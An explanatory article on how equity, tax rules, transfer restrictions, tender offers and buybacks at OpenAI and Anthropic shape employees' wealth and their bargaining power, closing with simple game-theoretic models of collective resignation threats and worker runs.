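# How private-company equity and secondary share sales shape employee influence over AI labs

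## What do employees of a private AI company own, and when can they sell it?

Employee equity is pay in the form of an ownership claim on the employer: shares, options to buy shares, or units that carry a right to profits. If a company's stock trades on an exchange, employees can usually turn their equity into cash within days. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, and its staff can sell only when the company lets them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is private. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was private from its founding in 2021 until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

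Stock-based pay at OpenAI averages about $1.5 million per employee and totals roughly 46% of the company's revenue, according to Fortune (2026). These amounts are unusual even for the technology industry. They give employees a reason to care who runs the company and at what price its shares next sell. The company, however, controls when employees can turn their stake into cash. How much power each side has as a result depends on the contracts, whose terms vary considerably.

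### Options, RSUs and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, called the exercise price. The holder can still buy at that price if the share rises, and can let the option lapse if it falls. The law firm Goodwin (2023) explains that young companies favour options partly because a low share price leaves plenty of room for gain, and partly because the holder usually chooses when to pay the exercise price and the tax that comes with it.

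That tax can be due long before the employee receives any cash. US law divides options into two kinds. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Topic no. 427, Stock options*, the holder of a "nonstatutory" option normally owes nothing when it is granted, but on exercising it must report the market value of the shares, minus the price paid, as income. This applies even if the holder cannot sell the shares. The holder of an "incentive" option owes no ordinary income tax at exercise. If they keep the shares for at least two years after the grant and one year after exercise, the eventual profit counts as a capital gain, which is taxed at a lower rate.

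The paper gain from exercising incentive options can still be taxed under the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that some taxpayers must use, according to the NCEO's *Stock Options and the Alternative Minimum Tax (AMT)*. The incentive rules also cover only $100,000 of stock per employee, measured at its value on the grant date, that first becomes exercisable in any one year, according to the IRS's *Equity (Stock)* (2024), a guide for tax auditors. Most of a large grant at an AI lab would fall outside that limit.

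A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the holder a share once they have met set conditions, and the holder pays nothing for it. The IRS guide classes it as an unsecured and unfunded promise, so the employee owns no stock until the company delivers the share. At a listed company, the usual condition is working there for a set period. The company delivers the shares in instalments, their value on the day of delivery counts as wages, and the employee sells a few of them to pay the tax.

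Employees of a private company have no market in which to sell a few shares to pay the tax. Private companies therefore often add a second condition to the award. Besides serving the required time, the employee must wait for the company to be sold or to hold an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, before the award expires. Goodwin gives five or seven years from the grant as common terms. No tax is due until both conditions are met. The expiry date matters because the tax rules allow this delay only if there is a meaningful risk that the employee never receives the shares. An employee can work all four years of a four-year grant and still receive no shares if the award expires before a sale or IPO.

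Employees who resign may keep or lose their RSUs, depending on the terms of the grant. According to Goodwin, most companies let them keep the units for which they have already served the required time, and these become shares if the company lists before the units expire. Other companies require employees to still be on the payroll at the listing, so those who leave earlier forfeit all their units. Carta, which sells software for managing share records, calls this a "must be present to win" condition in its guide *Single-trigger vs. double-trigger RSU*.

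Some late-stage private companies drop the listing condition and deliver shares once employees have worked there long enough. Employees then owe tax when they receive the shares, even if no one is buying them. Carta suggests that the company withhold shares equal in value to the tax and pay the tax from its own cash. Under US law, employees of a private company can also choose to postpone the income tax for up to five years if the company has a written plan that covers at least 80% of its employees. According to the IRS guide, the postponement ends early if the stock becomes transferable or starts trading on an exchange.

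For years, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of RSUs or options, as Sherwood News reported, because its investors and employees held claims on a subsidiary's profits rather than ordinary stock. The Information described the units as "essentially, rights to future OpenAI profits". OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so in practice employees could turn PPUs into money only by selling them. Holders paid no exercise price, and the gain on a sale typically counted as a capital gain, according to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's leaflet for OpenAI staff. OpenAI's for-profit arm has had conventional stock since a reorganisation announced on 28 October 2025. Newer grants are RSUs, and Aspiriant expects their value to be taxed as ordinary income when holders can sell.

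All of these instruments vest, meaning that the employee comes to own the grant in stages, usually over about four years. Under the usual schedule, the employee gets nothing for the first twelve months and then a quarter of the grant at once, which is called a cliff. Walker (2025) reported in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that OpenAI abolished its cliff in December 2025, and new hires there now earn equity from their first day. People commonly call an RSU "vested" once its holder has worked the required time, but legally an RSU that still depends on a listing has not fully vested.

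### Why a holder cannot simply sell

Contractual restrictions can still prevent an employee with vested equity and a willing buyer from selling. OpenAI (2025) stated in a public notice that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. The rule also covers pledges, so a holder needs the same consent to use the equity as security for a bank loan. Before its listing, Anthropic had a similar rule in its bylaws. Anthropic (2026) warned that it would not recognise any sale that its board of directors had not approved, which would leave the buyer with no rights as a stockholder.

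Private companies also commonly hold a right of first refusal. A shareholder who finds a buyer must first offer the shares to the company at the same price. This right deters buyers even when the company doesn't use it, because they can spend weeks on a deal and then lose it. If the company does use it, the seller still gets paid. The power to withhold consent is much stronger, because it lets the company block a sale without buying the shares itself.

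Securities law also limits how holders may resell privately sold stock, in return for sparing the company the disclosure duties of a public offering. According to OpenAI's notice, a buyer or seller who breaks these rules may be liable, and the transfer may be undone. The pool of buyers is also small, because private deals are largely limited to "accredited" investors. According to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*, an individual generally qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or an income above $200,000 in each of the previous two years.

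Intermediaries have tried to get around these restrictions with special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies set up to hold one investment. The SPV holds the shares, and outsiders buy stakes in the SPV. But an employee still needs approval to move shares into an SPV, because that is itself a transfer, as the finance newsletter OnlyCFO pointed out. Anthropic refused to let SPVs hold its stock at all. OpenAI's notice also covers "forward" contracts, in which a holder promises now to hand over shares later, and digital tokens that represent its equity.

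Both notices give the companies' own account of their rights and don't show whether those rights will be enforced. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) described the company as cracking down "at least rhetorically". The threat can discourage sales even without a lawsuit, because a buyer who might end up with a void contract will demand a steep discount or stay away.

The remaining option is a tender offer, a sale that the company organises, in which eligible holders may sell up to a limit, at one price, during a set period. The buyers are usually investment firms. A tender offer is a secondary sale, meaning that existing holders sell their shares and receive the money. In a primary round, the company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. Anthropic's stock-market offering included both new and existing shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the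 disclosure document for the listing, specified that the company would receive nothing from the shares that existing holders sold.

RSUs that still await a listing are hard to include in tender offers. A tender offer typically does not count as the event that the contract requires, so the company has to waive that condition for the units on sale. According to Carta, a company can safely do this once. After repeated waivers, the tax authority would probably conclude that the RSUs were no longer at risk of forfeiture, and every employee who had met the time requirement would then owe income tax on them, even without having sold any. Carta promotes RSUs without a listing condition, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But *Structuring employee liquidity opportunities for private companies* (2026), a guide for practitioners from the law firm Davis Polk, also treats the problem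 as a main subject. PPUs have no listing condition, so they were probably easier to sell in repeated tender offers.

The parties to any such deal negotiate a share price, which is then multiplied by the total number of shares to give the company's valuation. In Anthropic's offering, investors bought 980 million shares, roughly one in eighteen, at $83 each. They paid about $81 billion, and the share price put the company's valuation at about $1.5 trillion. An employee's paper wealth is part of that valuation, but nobody has offered to buy the whole company at that price, and private sales can take place well above or below the valuation from the latest primary round.

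### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an engineer joins a private AI company and receives 100,000 units, each tied to one share worth $10. The grant is worth $1 million and vests evenly over four years. Two years later, investors value the company at ten times the earlier figure. If the number of shares has not changed, each is now worth $100. (In reality, a company that raises money issues new shares, so the share price rises by less than the valuation.) On paper, the whole grant is now worth $10 million, and half of it has vested.

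This example assumes a 40% tax rate on wages and 23.8% on capital gains, the top rate for 2023 in TurboTax's *Incentive Stock Options*, and ignores state tax. It also assumes that when the company holds a tender offer, each person may sell a fifth of their vested units, or 10,000 units. The outcome depends on the type of equity they hold.

| | RSUs that also need a listing | Nonstatutory options, exercise price $10 | Profit units like OpenAI's PPUs |
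|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wealth, whole grant | $10 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| Paper wealth, vested half | $5 million | $4.5 million | $5 million |
| Unvested half, lost by leaving today | $5 million | $4.5 million | $5 million |
| Price of keeping the vested half | Nothing | $500,000 to exercise, plus tax | Nothing |
| Tax on the vested half at today's price | $2 million, at the listing | $1.8 million, at exercise | $1.19 million, at sale |
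| Cash today without a tender offer | None | None | None |
| Cash from a tender offer, after tax | $600,000 | $540,000 | $762,000 |

The RSU column is based on the assumptions that the company waives the listing condition for the units being sold and that employees who leave keep the units that have met the time condition. In the last column, the full sale price of a profit unit counts as gain.

Suppose an engineer received equity worth about $1 million on the first day, and the unvested part is now worth about $5 million. An engineer who resigns today gives up that $5 million. Unvested equity therefore gives employees a reason to stay, which grows stronger as the company's valuation rises, even if the company grants no more shares. It weakens each month as shares vest, unless the company grants more.

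Vested options can also discourage the engineer from leaving, even though they have been earned. Keeping the vested half of the grant after resigning means finding $2.3 million in cash to buy shares that may be impossible to sell. Incentive options lose their tax treatment if the holder exercises them more than three months after leaving, according to the online guide *Taxation of Employee Stock Options*, and many companies set a similar deadline for exercising options at all. At most 40% of this grant could qualify for the incentive treatment, because it vests at $250,000 a year in grant-date value. An engineer who can't raise the money loses the vested options as well as the unvested ones, which doubles the cost of resigning to $9 million.

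A departing employee who does find the money could still lose some of it. If the share price falls to $30 before the company next permits a sale, the 50,000 shares will be worth $1.5 million, and the employee will already have paid $2.3 million. Wilson (2026) noted in *AI liquidity*, a trade journal report, that employees of companies that stay private for years may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it.

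An employee who leaves with RSUs owes nothing on departure but may never be paid for them. If the company lists before the units expire, the vested half pays out. The employee loses the $5 million if it doesn't, or if the contract has a "present to win" clause, which requires holders to still work at the company when it lists. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing employees with the loss of vested units.

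An employee can therefore sell far less equity than has vested. In the RSU case, $5 million of the engineer's $10 million on paper has vested. The engineer can sell $1 million of that during a tender offer and ends up with $600,000 in cash. In a year without a tender offer, the engineer can sell nothing. The other $4 million in vested units ties the engineer to the company even after resigning, because its value depends on how well the company does and selling it requires the company's permission.

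### What the company decides

Within the limits of tax and securities law, the company decides when employees may sell, how much they may sell, and who may take part. Its most basic choice is whether to hold a tender offer at all, since employees cannot call one themselves. CTech, writing about OpenAI in August 2026, observed that private companies have come to use tender offers to get cash to employees without the exposure of an IPO. If the company lists its shares, it loses this control once any lock-up (a period after an IPO when existing holders may not sell) ends.

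*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune, describes the rules of OpenAI's December 2024 tender offer, citing a source with knowledge of the deal. Holders had until 24 December to decide whether to sell. Each could sell up to $10 million of vested equity, but only if they had received it more than two years earlier. If holders offered more than the buyer wanted, current employees could still sell the full $10 million each, while the company assured former employees of only $2 million each. These terms were better for former employees than OpenAI's earlier rules, which made it harder for them to take part and penalized those who had gone to work for a competitor.

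## Who buys employees' shares, and who sets the terms?

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was the buyer in OpenAI's December 2024 tender offer. It paid $210 a share, which Goldman noted was in line with the price in OpenAI's primary round two months earlier. Employees did not negotiate that price, and they have had little say over the terms of the large sales since. The company sets the terms and chooses the buyers. Investors can press for changes, and employees choose how much to sell, up to the limit they are given.

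| Date | Company | Valuation | Amount sold | Buyer | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | SoftBank | About 400 current and former staff with equity more than two years old | $10 million |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI | $300 billion | $1 billion | SoftBank | Employees | – |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price | Current and former staff, after two years; more than 600 sold | $30 million |
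| February to April 2026 | Anthropic | $350 billion | Less than the $6 billion that investors had lined up | Outside investors | Current and former staff with at least one year's service | – |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff | – |

Unnamed people who knew about the deals disclosed most of these terms. Both companies also held other sales. Clark reported in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* that Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm, led an offer for OpenAI staff shares in 2023. Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion. Wilson, summarising reporting by The Information, says OpenAI had completed at least eight sales in the five years to June 2026, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. The table's three OpenAI sales before that date total about $9.1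 billion, so the earlier ones were probably small by comparison.

OpenAI's October 2025 share sale valued the company at $500 billion. Bloomberg and Reuters each reported this figure when the deal closed, in Ghaffary's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025) and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI hits US$500 billion valuation after share sale to SoftBank, others* (2025). Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026) put it at around $400 billion, and a figure of about $150 billion also circulates. The lowest figure probably comes from confusion with OpenAI's primary round of October 2024, which raised $6.6 billion, the same amount as the 2025 sale, at a valuation of $157 billion.

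The valuations in the table are also not all on the same basis. A "pre-money" valuation excludes the cash raised in a primary round, and a "post-money" valuation includes it. Anthropic's $350 billion is pre-money. Its February 2026 round added $30 billion, which made the post-money valuation $380 billion at the same share price. OpenAI's $852 billion includes the $122 billion it raised in March 2026, so its pre-money valuation was $730 billion. OpenAI's headline valuation was therefore 70% higher in the August 2026 sale than in the October 2025 sale, but employees received only about 46% more per share, or less if OpenAI issued other shares in between.

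### Why investors buy from staff

A primary round has a limited size, and the company decides how much each investor gets. SoftBank reportedly put $500 million into OpenAI's October 2024 round. Two months later, it offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from employees. The tender offer gave SoftBank a much larger stake than the primary round had. SoftBank may have wanted more stock in October than OpenAI would sell it, but this is an inference from the amounts.

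OpenAI's share prices in 2025 are some evidence that investors could not buy all the stock they wanted from the company. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reports that in August, investors were negotiating to buy staff shares at a $500 billion valuation while OpenAI was still collecting money for a primary round at $300 billion. Investors who could buy as much as they wanted in the primary round would have paid about 40% less. However, the lower price was set earlier in the year, and OpenAI may have filled most of the round by August.

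SoftBank did not have this access problem in 2025, because it was leading the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. It still bought another $1 billion of stock from OpenAI employees at that valuation, in a separate deal that closed by August. According to Clark, negotiations for that deal began before the talks about a sale at $500 billion. When the October sale closed at the higher valuation, SoftBank's $1 billion of shares had a paper value of roughly $1.7 billion. The employees who sold to SoftBank had given up that gain, in some cases only a few months before they could have sold at the higher price. SoftBank also bought shares in the October sale, so it did not buy from employees only when the price was low.

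OpenAI raised the limit on share sales from $10 million to $30 million per person in autumn 2025 because investors asked it to, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Investors had a practical reason to ask, since long-serving employees held the largest stakes and a $10 million limit would have prevented investors from buying most of that stock.

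### What the company gains

A tender offer brings the company no money and takes work to organise. The usual explanation for holding one is that it helps to keep staff. Ghaffary and Clark both described OpenAI's October 2025 sale in the context of recruitment by Meta, which was offering some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Several OpenAI employees had already left for Meta that year, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. OpenAI declined to comment on the sale, so the link to Meta is the reporters' interpretation.

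If a tender offer helps a lab keep its employees, it must do so mainly by changing what they expect. The shares on sale have already vested, and former employees can sell too, so nobody has to stay to keep the money. But employees who have seen colleagues turn equity into cash have reason to believe that their own unvested equity will be worth something, which makes a rival's offer of cash or listed shares less attractive. The sale also gives people money that could help them afford to leave.

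Companies may also have little choice about allowing share sales. According to Wilson, Javier Avalos, chief executive of the private-market data firm Caplight, said that many OpenAI employees had held fully vested stock for a long time, and that a company at that stage starts "to feel a lot of pressure to provide liquidity". Employees can complain or resign if no sale comes, so on this account a sale is partly a concession to them. Avalos has an interest in presenting such sales as necessary, because his business depends on trading in private shares.

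The price itself is useful to the company. In October 2025, buyers bought only about 1.3% of OpenAI, but newspapers applied the price to the whole company and called it the world's most valuable start-up, ahead of the rocket company SpaceX at $400 billion. The price also raised the paper wealth of every employee, including those who sold nothing. Ghaffary cautioned that a valuation from a secondary sale is separate from one set in a primary round. In this case, investors in the March 2026 round paid more, valuing OpenAI at $730 billion before counting the new money.

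A company-run sale also lets the company choose its owners. Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer, the three firms in early talks about the October 2025 sale, had all invested in OpenAI before. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, described itself to Ghaffary as a significant investor "across multiple funding rounds". The stock therefore went largely to existing investors. OpenAI also chose who could sell. Start-ups sometimes let early investors sell in a tender offer, but OpenAI excluded them in 2025, according to Clark, so employees did not have to compete with large funds for the buyers' money.

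### Why OpenAI bought the shares itself

In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in a tender offer with no outside buyer, paying the price of its March primary round. The Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed reports from people with knowledge of the deal that planning had begun after that round, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). In another Chinese account of the same reporting, *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*, 赵 wrote that the money came from OpenAI's own balance sheet.

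OpenAI's buyback was similar to an ordinary tender offer. OpenAI had just sold new shares for $122 billion, and it then spent $7 billion on existing shares at the same price. This had nearly the same result as if the investors had put $115 billion into the company and paid $7 billion directly to employees. One difference is that a company normally cancels the shares it buys back or holds them without voting them, so every remaining holder owns a slightly larger part of the company. In this case each remaining stake grew by about 0.8%, so a 1% stake would have become 1.008%.

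OpenAI has not publicly explained why it used its own cash, but the advantages are fairly clear. It did not have to find buyers, give them financial information or negotiate the price and limits with them. It also added no new shareholders while it was preparing to go public, having filed confidentially for an IPO in June. Employees could get some cash before a listing whose date was uncertain.

A company that buys back employees' shares can't spend that money on anything else. Ghaffary noted in 2025 that OpenAI had yet to make a profit, and The Information expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to need far more capital for computing than staff sales involve. The $7 billion buyback equaled about 6% of what OpenAI had raised in March. OpenAI could afford it because investors had recently given the company an unusually large sum, and few start-ups could fund a similar buyback.

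A buyback is also a poor test of what the shares are worth. OpenAI both bought the shares and set the price, so the unchanged valuation is weak evidence for 赵's conclusion that the company's value had held steady since March. An outside investor might have offered less, particularly as Anthropic's valuation had by then passed OpenAI's, or might have offered more. The deal shows that OpenAI was willing to pay the March price and enough employees were willing to accept it. By contrast, SoftBank, Thrive and the other buyers in October 2025 were risking their own money on the price.

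### How the rules decide who becomes rich

Two employees with equally valuable equity can get very different amounts of cash, depending on when they joined. In December 2024, OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees, but only about 400 people could sell shares. Some of those had already left, so fewer than one in five current employees could have been eligible. The rest held equity priced at a $157 billion valuation but couldn't sell it.

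A minimum service period excludes many employees at a fast-growing company. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, half the staff have worked there for less than one year, and three-quarters for less than two. OpenAI's two-year rule would exclude three-quarters of that company's employees. Anthropic required one year of service for its 2026 sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, which would exclude half.

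Reports differ on what the two-year requirement in OpenAI's October 2025 sale measured. Clark wrote that the sale was open to people who had spent at least two years at the company. The Decoder reported that employees had to have held the shares for two years, which matches the rule from 2024. The second version is stricter, because an employee who joined in 2021 and received a further grant in 2024 could sell stock from the first grant but not from the second. A holding requirement therefore favours older grants, which have also gained the most. Some of OpenAI's earliest shares had risen more than a hundredfold in seven years.

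Many of the people who sold shares in October 2025 had not had a chance to sell since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of at most $11 million each. About 75 of them, no more than an eighth of the sellers, sold the full $30 million each. Together they received around $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The others sold about $8 million each on average.

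The limit per person therefore mattered to a fairly small group of long-serving employees. The others were limited by how much they had vested and how old their grants were. The largest holdings far exceed the $30 million limit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that his stake was worth roughly $30 billion, a thousand times as much. Someone with a stake that large still depends on the company's future share price, however many tender offers the company holds.

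Former employees' ability to sell depends on the same rules. OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would take part equally in its annual sales, but that December it gave current staff priority. Goldman noted that under the looser rules, even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, seemed to qualify to sell any OpenAI equity they still owned. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its staff took part.

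### Why employees sold less than investors wanted

In 2024, OpenAI calculated that $2 billion of stock was eligible for sale, but SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion, so employees might have wanted to sell more than it would buy. By October 2025, OpenAI had allowed holders to sell more than $10 billion, but they sold only $6.6 billion. A person familiar with the deal suggested to Ghaffary that the gap could show employees' confidence in the business.

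Anthropic's sale in 2026 had a similar outcome. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company began arranging it in early February, alongside its primary round and at the same pre-money valuation. Investors set aside between $5 billion and $6 billion. When the sale closed, some received all the stock they had asked for and others only part of it, according to Drecksler's *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* (2026). The exact amount sold is uncertain, but The Information's estimates give a rough ceiling. Employees and early investors of OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of stock in five years, and OpenAI's employees accounted for more than $9 billion, leaving less than $5 billion for all of Anthropic's sales.

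Drecksler attributed the shortfall to employees' optimism before an expected IPO. They had good reason to be optimistic, because the price dated from February and did not reflect Anthropic's growth since then. By April, its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $19 billion a month earlier. By June, Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, so someone who had sold in April would have missed a gain of well over 100%.

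The shortfall could also have explanations other than optimism. The $6 billion was what investors hoped to buy, and there is no sign that employees had promised to sell that much. Anthropic was young and growing quickly, so many of its staff had little vested stock or had worked there for less than a year. Some of those who could sell may have wanted only enough money for a house or a tax bill. A sale can also fall short because a few people with very large holdings wait, even if most employees sell everything they can. The totals don't show which of these explanations applies.

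Holding back shares did not get employees a better price in the same sale. In an ordinary market, a shortage of sellers pushes the price up until more come forward. A tender offer has no such mechanism, and Anthropic's sale closed at a $350 billion valuation even though investors wanted more stock. Employees could instead wait for the next opportunity to sell, which suited those who did not need the money soon.

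### Why the labs warn against unauthorised vehicles

Investors left without stock after such a sale look for it elsewhere, including through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) that promise to supply it. The labs' warnings have become stricter as this demand has grown. Axios reported that start-ups normally require board approval for transfers of common stock, the kind employees usually hold. Restrictions on preferred stock, which investors usually hold, are less uniform but become common once a company is worth more than $10 billion. Anthropic applied its restrictions to both.

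One purpose of the warnings is to protect the public. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said anyone offering its shares to the general public was probably committing fraud or selling something that might have no value. Even an honest SPV can be a bad purchase. The newsletter OnlyCFO complained of "fees on top of fees", which arise when one SPV buys into another and each manager charges a fee. If two managers each charge 10% at entry, an outsider who pays $100 gets a claim on $81 of stock.

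The company also has its own reasons to oppose unauthorised SPVs. They let employees sell without following the two-year rule, the limit per person or the official price. If enough employees used them, tender offers would become much less useful for keeping staff. The trades would also produce prices the company had not agreed to, and an unwelcome investor or a competitor could acquire a stake without the company knowing. OnlyCFO adds that finance and legal departments dislike the extra work of tracking ownership and complying with the law.

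The warnings don't reliably separate real offers from false ones. Anthropic named the trading platforms Forge and Hiive among the firms it warned about. Both replied that they handle only transfers the issuing company has approved. Forge asked Anthropic to take it off the list and added a warning about unapproved sales to its Anthropic page. Anthropic declined to tell Axios whether it approves any share transfers, so outsiders had no simple way to find out whether a sale outside the tender offers could be approved.

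Some SPVs may also hold genuine stock. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned a large stake in Anthropic before it collapsed in 2022, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake. Many of the buyers were apparently SPVs, according to OnlyCFO, which criticised Anthropic for not acknowledging this in its warning. If so, the ban on SPVs was less absolute in practice than in the warning, and a buyer would have to trace an SPV's shares to their source to know what they were worth.

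### Do the buyers gain any control?

Buyers of staff shares get a claim on the company's future value but hardly any formal power, partly because the sales are small. At least five investors split the October 2025 sale, which covered 1.3% of OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff had sold the full $6 billion in 2026, the buyers would together have received about 1.7% of the company.

A buyer's rights depend more on the type of equity than on the amount. Investors in a primary round usually receive preferred stock, which gets paid first if the company fails or sells for a low price. They can also negotiate for a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or regular financial reports. Employees' common stock carries none of these rights, so a buyer who pays the preferred price for it gets a weaker claim for the same money, unless the company agrees to improve the terms. Buyers accepted this at OpenAI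 and Anthropic, which suggests that they cared mainly about the price rising.

At OpenAI, the legal structure gave buyers even less control. The October 2025 sale closed a few weeks before the company's reorganisation, when staff still held most of their equity as profit participation units (PPUs) and OpenAI's nonprofit parent governed the company. A buyer who took every unit employees offered would still have had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

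For its stock market listing, Anthropic designed a share structure that would give ordinary shareholders votes but not control. Its registration statement, filed in October 2026, gives each Class A share, the kind offered to the public, one vote. Just before completing the offering, Anthropic was to issue a company owned by its seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board through another class of stock. Even an investor who bought all the Class A shares therefore could not win a general vote that the founders opposed or replace most of the directors. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but normally no vote.

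Buyers can still have informal influence, especially if they invest repeatedly. OpenAI needed very large sums in 2025 and 2026, and SoftBank regularly bought its employees' shares and led its $40 billion round. A company in that position has reason to listen to such an investor, however many votes the investor holds. In the clearest documented case, the investors successfully requested a higher limit on employees' sales in October 2025. The request concerned the terms of the sale itself, and it allowed about 75 employees to sell up to $20 million more each.

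## How does equity give employees power over their employer, and the employer power over them?

Investors who buy staff shares gain little formal power, and the employees who sell to them have little either. Employees' influence comes mainly from being hard to replace. The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of using that influence in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or stay and press for change ("voice").

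Being able to leave an organization easily (exit) can weaken efforts to change it from within (voice). In Hirschman's example, a state school's teaching declines and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to explain what is wrong. But a complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, and exit sometimes prompts voice. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest for change.

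Unvested equity keeps people at a company who might otherwise have left, because they would lose it by leaving. It also gives them a financial reason to care about how managers run the company. But it weakens their complaints, because managers know that resigning would cost these employees a lot of money. Some may keep quiet to protect the value of their stake. Researchers have examined this possibility in work on stock options and whistleblowing.

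Equity also ties employees' wealth to the same share price. A decision that damages the company costs all of them money at once, and it also reduces how much each would give up by leaving. A short model with invented numbers shows how equity that gives the employer power over each employee can then give the staff power over the employer.

### Why a joint threat can work

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and engineers it could not quickly replace. Each holds unvested equity worth $5 million if the current leadership stays and $1.5 million if it leaves. Anyone who quits forfeits all of it. A rival offers each of them $3 million to move. Salaries are the same everywhere, and employees care only about money.

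In normal times, nobody leaves, because moving would cost each person $2 million. That sum also measures the employer's power over them. The company could make the job worse, and an employee would still stay if they valued the loss at less than $2 million, so a threat to resign over it would be a bluff.

Vesting weakens this hold. An employee who has vested 40% and can keep it would leave with $2 million of equity and receive $3 million from the rival, matching the $5 million from staying. With more than 40% vested, the employee gains by moving.

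Now suppose the board removes the leadership. Each stake falls to $1.5 million, so employees who had reason to refuse the rival's $3 million now have reason to accept it. If the staff threaten to leave unless the leaders return, the threat is credible, meaning they would be better off leaving if the board refused. They would still prefer the board to give in, because each would then have $5 million instead of $3 million.

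The rival's offer can change who runs the lab even if nobody accepts it. Without the offer, the next-best job might come with only $1 million of equity. Employees would then be better off staying under the new leaders with $1.5 million, and a board that understood this could wait for the protest to end.

The employees' threat to leave works only if the rival's offer is worth more than their stake would be without the old leaders, but less than it would be with them.

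| Change to the example | Staying under new leaders | Leaving for the rival | Staying if the old leaders return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $3 million | $5 million | Credible threat |
| The rival offers less | $1.5 million | $1 million | $5 million | Bluff |
| The stake loses less value | $4 million | $3 million | $5 million | Bluff |
| The board pays $2 million in cash for staying under new leaders | $3.5 million | $3 million | $5 million | Bluff |
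| The rival offers more | $1.5 million | $6 million | $5 million | Staff leave whatever the board does |

In the last case, the board gains nothing by giving in, so the staff have no bargaining power even though they have the best outside offer. A credible threat can also fail if the board would rather lose the staff than take the leaders back. Directors who own no equity, or whose duty is to a mission, may mind a fall in the share price less than employees do.

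### Why each signature depends on the others

A board cannot see each employee's finances, so it must judge from what employees say they will do. Suppose they circulate a letter threatening to leave, like the one most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023, and the board will give in if at least 60 of the 100 sign. If the letter fails, everyone takes the rival's offer, but those who signed lose $250,000, perhaps because the dispute delays their move. If it succeeds, those who refused to sign lose $100,000, perhaps through smaller grants from the returning leaders.

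| Number of other people who sign | Result of signing | Result of not signing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | $5 million | $4.9 million | Sign |
| Exactly 59 | $5 million | $3 million | Sign |
| 58 or fewer | $2.75 million | $3 million | Don't sign |

This game has two stable outcomes. No employees sign if they expect nobody else to, and all of them sign if they expect everyone else to, including people who have no strong view about the leadership. Their preferences about who should run the company are the same in both cases. A letter with 95 signatures is therefore weaker evidence of what employees believe than 95 decisions made independently would be.

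An employee who sees no chance of being the 60th signer needs to be about 71% sure that the letter will succeed for signing to be worthwhile. With a 5% chance of being the 60th signer, the required probability that 60 others will sign falls to about 39%, because providing that signature would be worth $2 million to the employee. Organisers can also reduce the risk by keeping the names private until they have 60. If they get fewer, the letter never goes to the board and the signers lose nothing.

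### When colleagues' departures reduce the value of a stake

The value of a stake depends on whether colleagues stay as well as on who leads the company, though the model so far has included only leadership. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) formally models this problem, much as economists model bank runs. In the paper, a firm hires workers it cannot easily replace, and its chance of success rises with the number who stay. The workers privately learn how the firm is doing, and then each decides, at the same time as the others, whether to stay or take an outside offer.

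Whether workers leave depends on how the offer compares with the expected pay from staying. If staying pays at least as well even for a worker whose colleagues have all left, everyone stays. If the offer is better even when all the colleagues remain, everyone leaves. Between these extremes, workers may all stay or all leave, depending on what they expect each other to do. Hoffmann and Vladimirov call it a worker run when everyone leaves in this middle range. A worker run leaves no worker better off than if all had stayed, and it can happen at a healthy firm.

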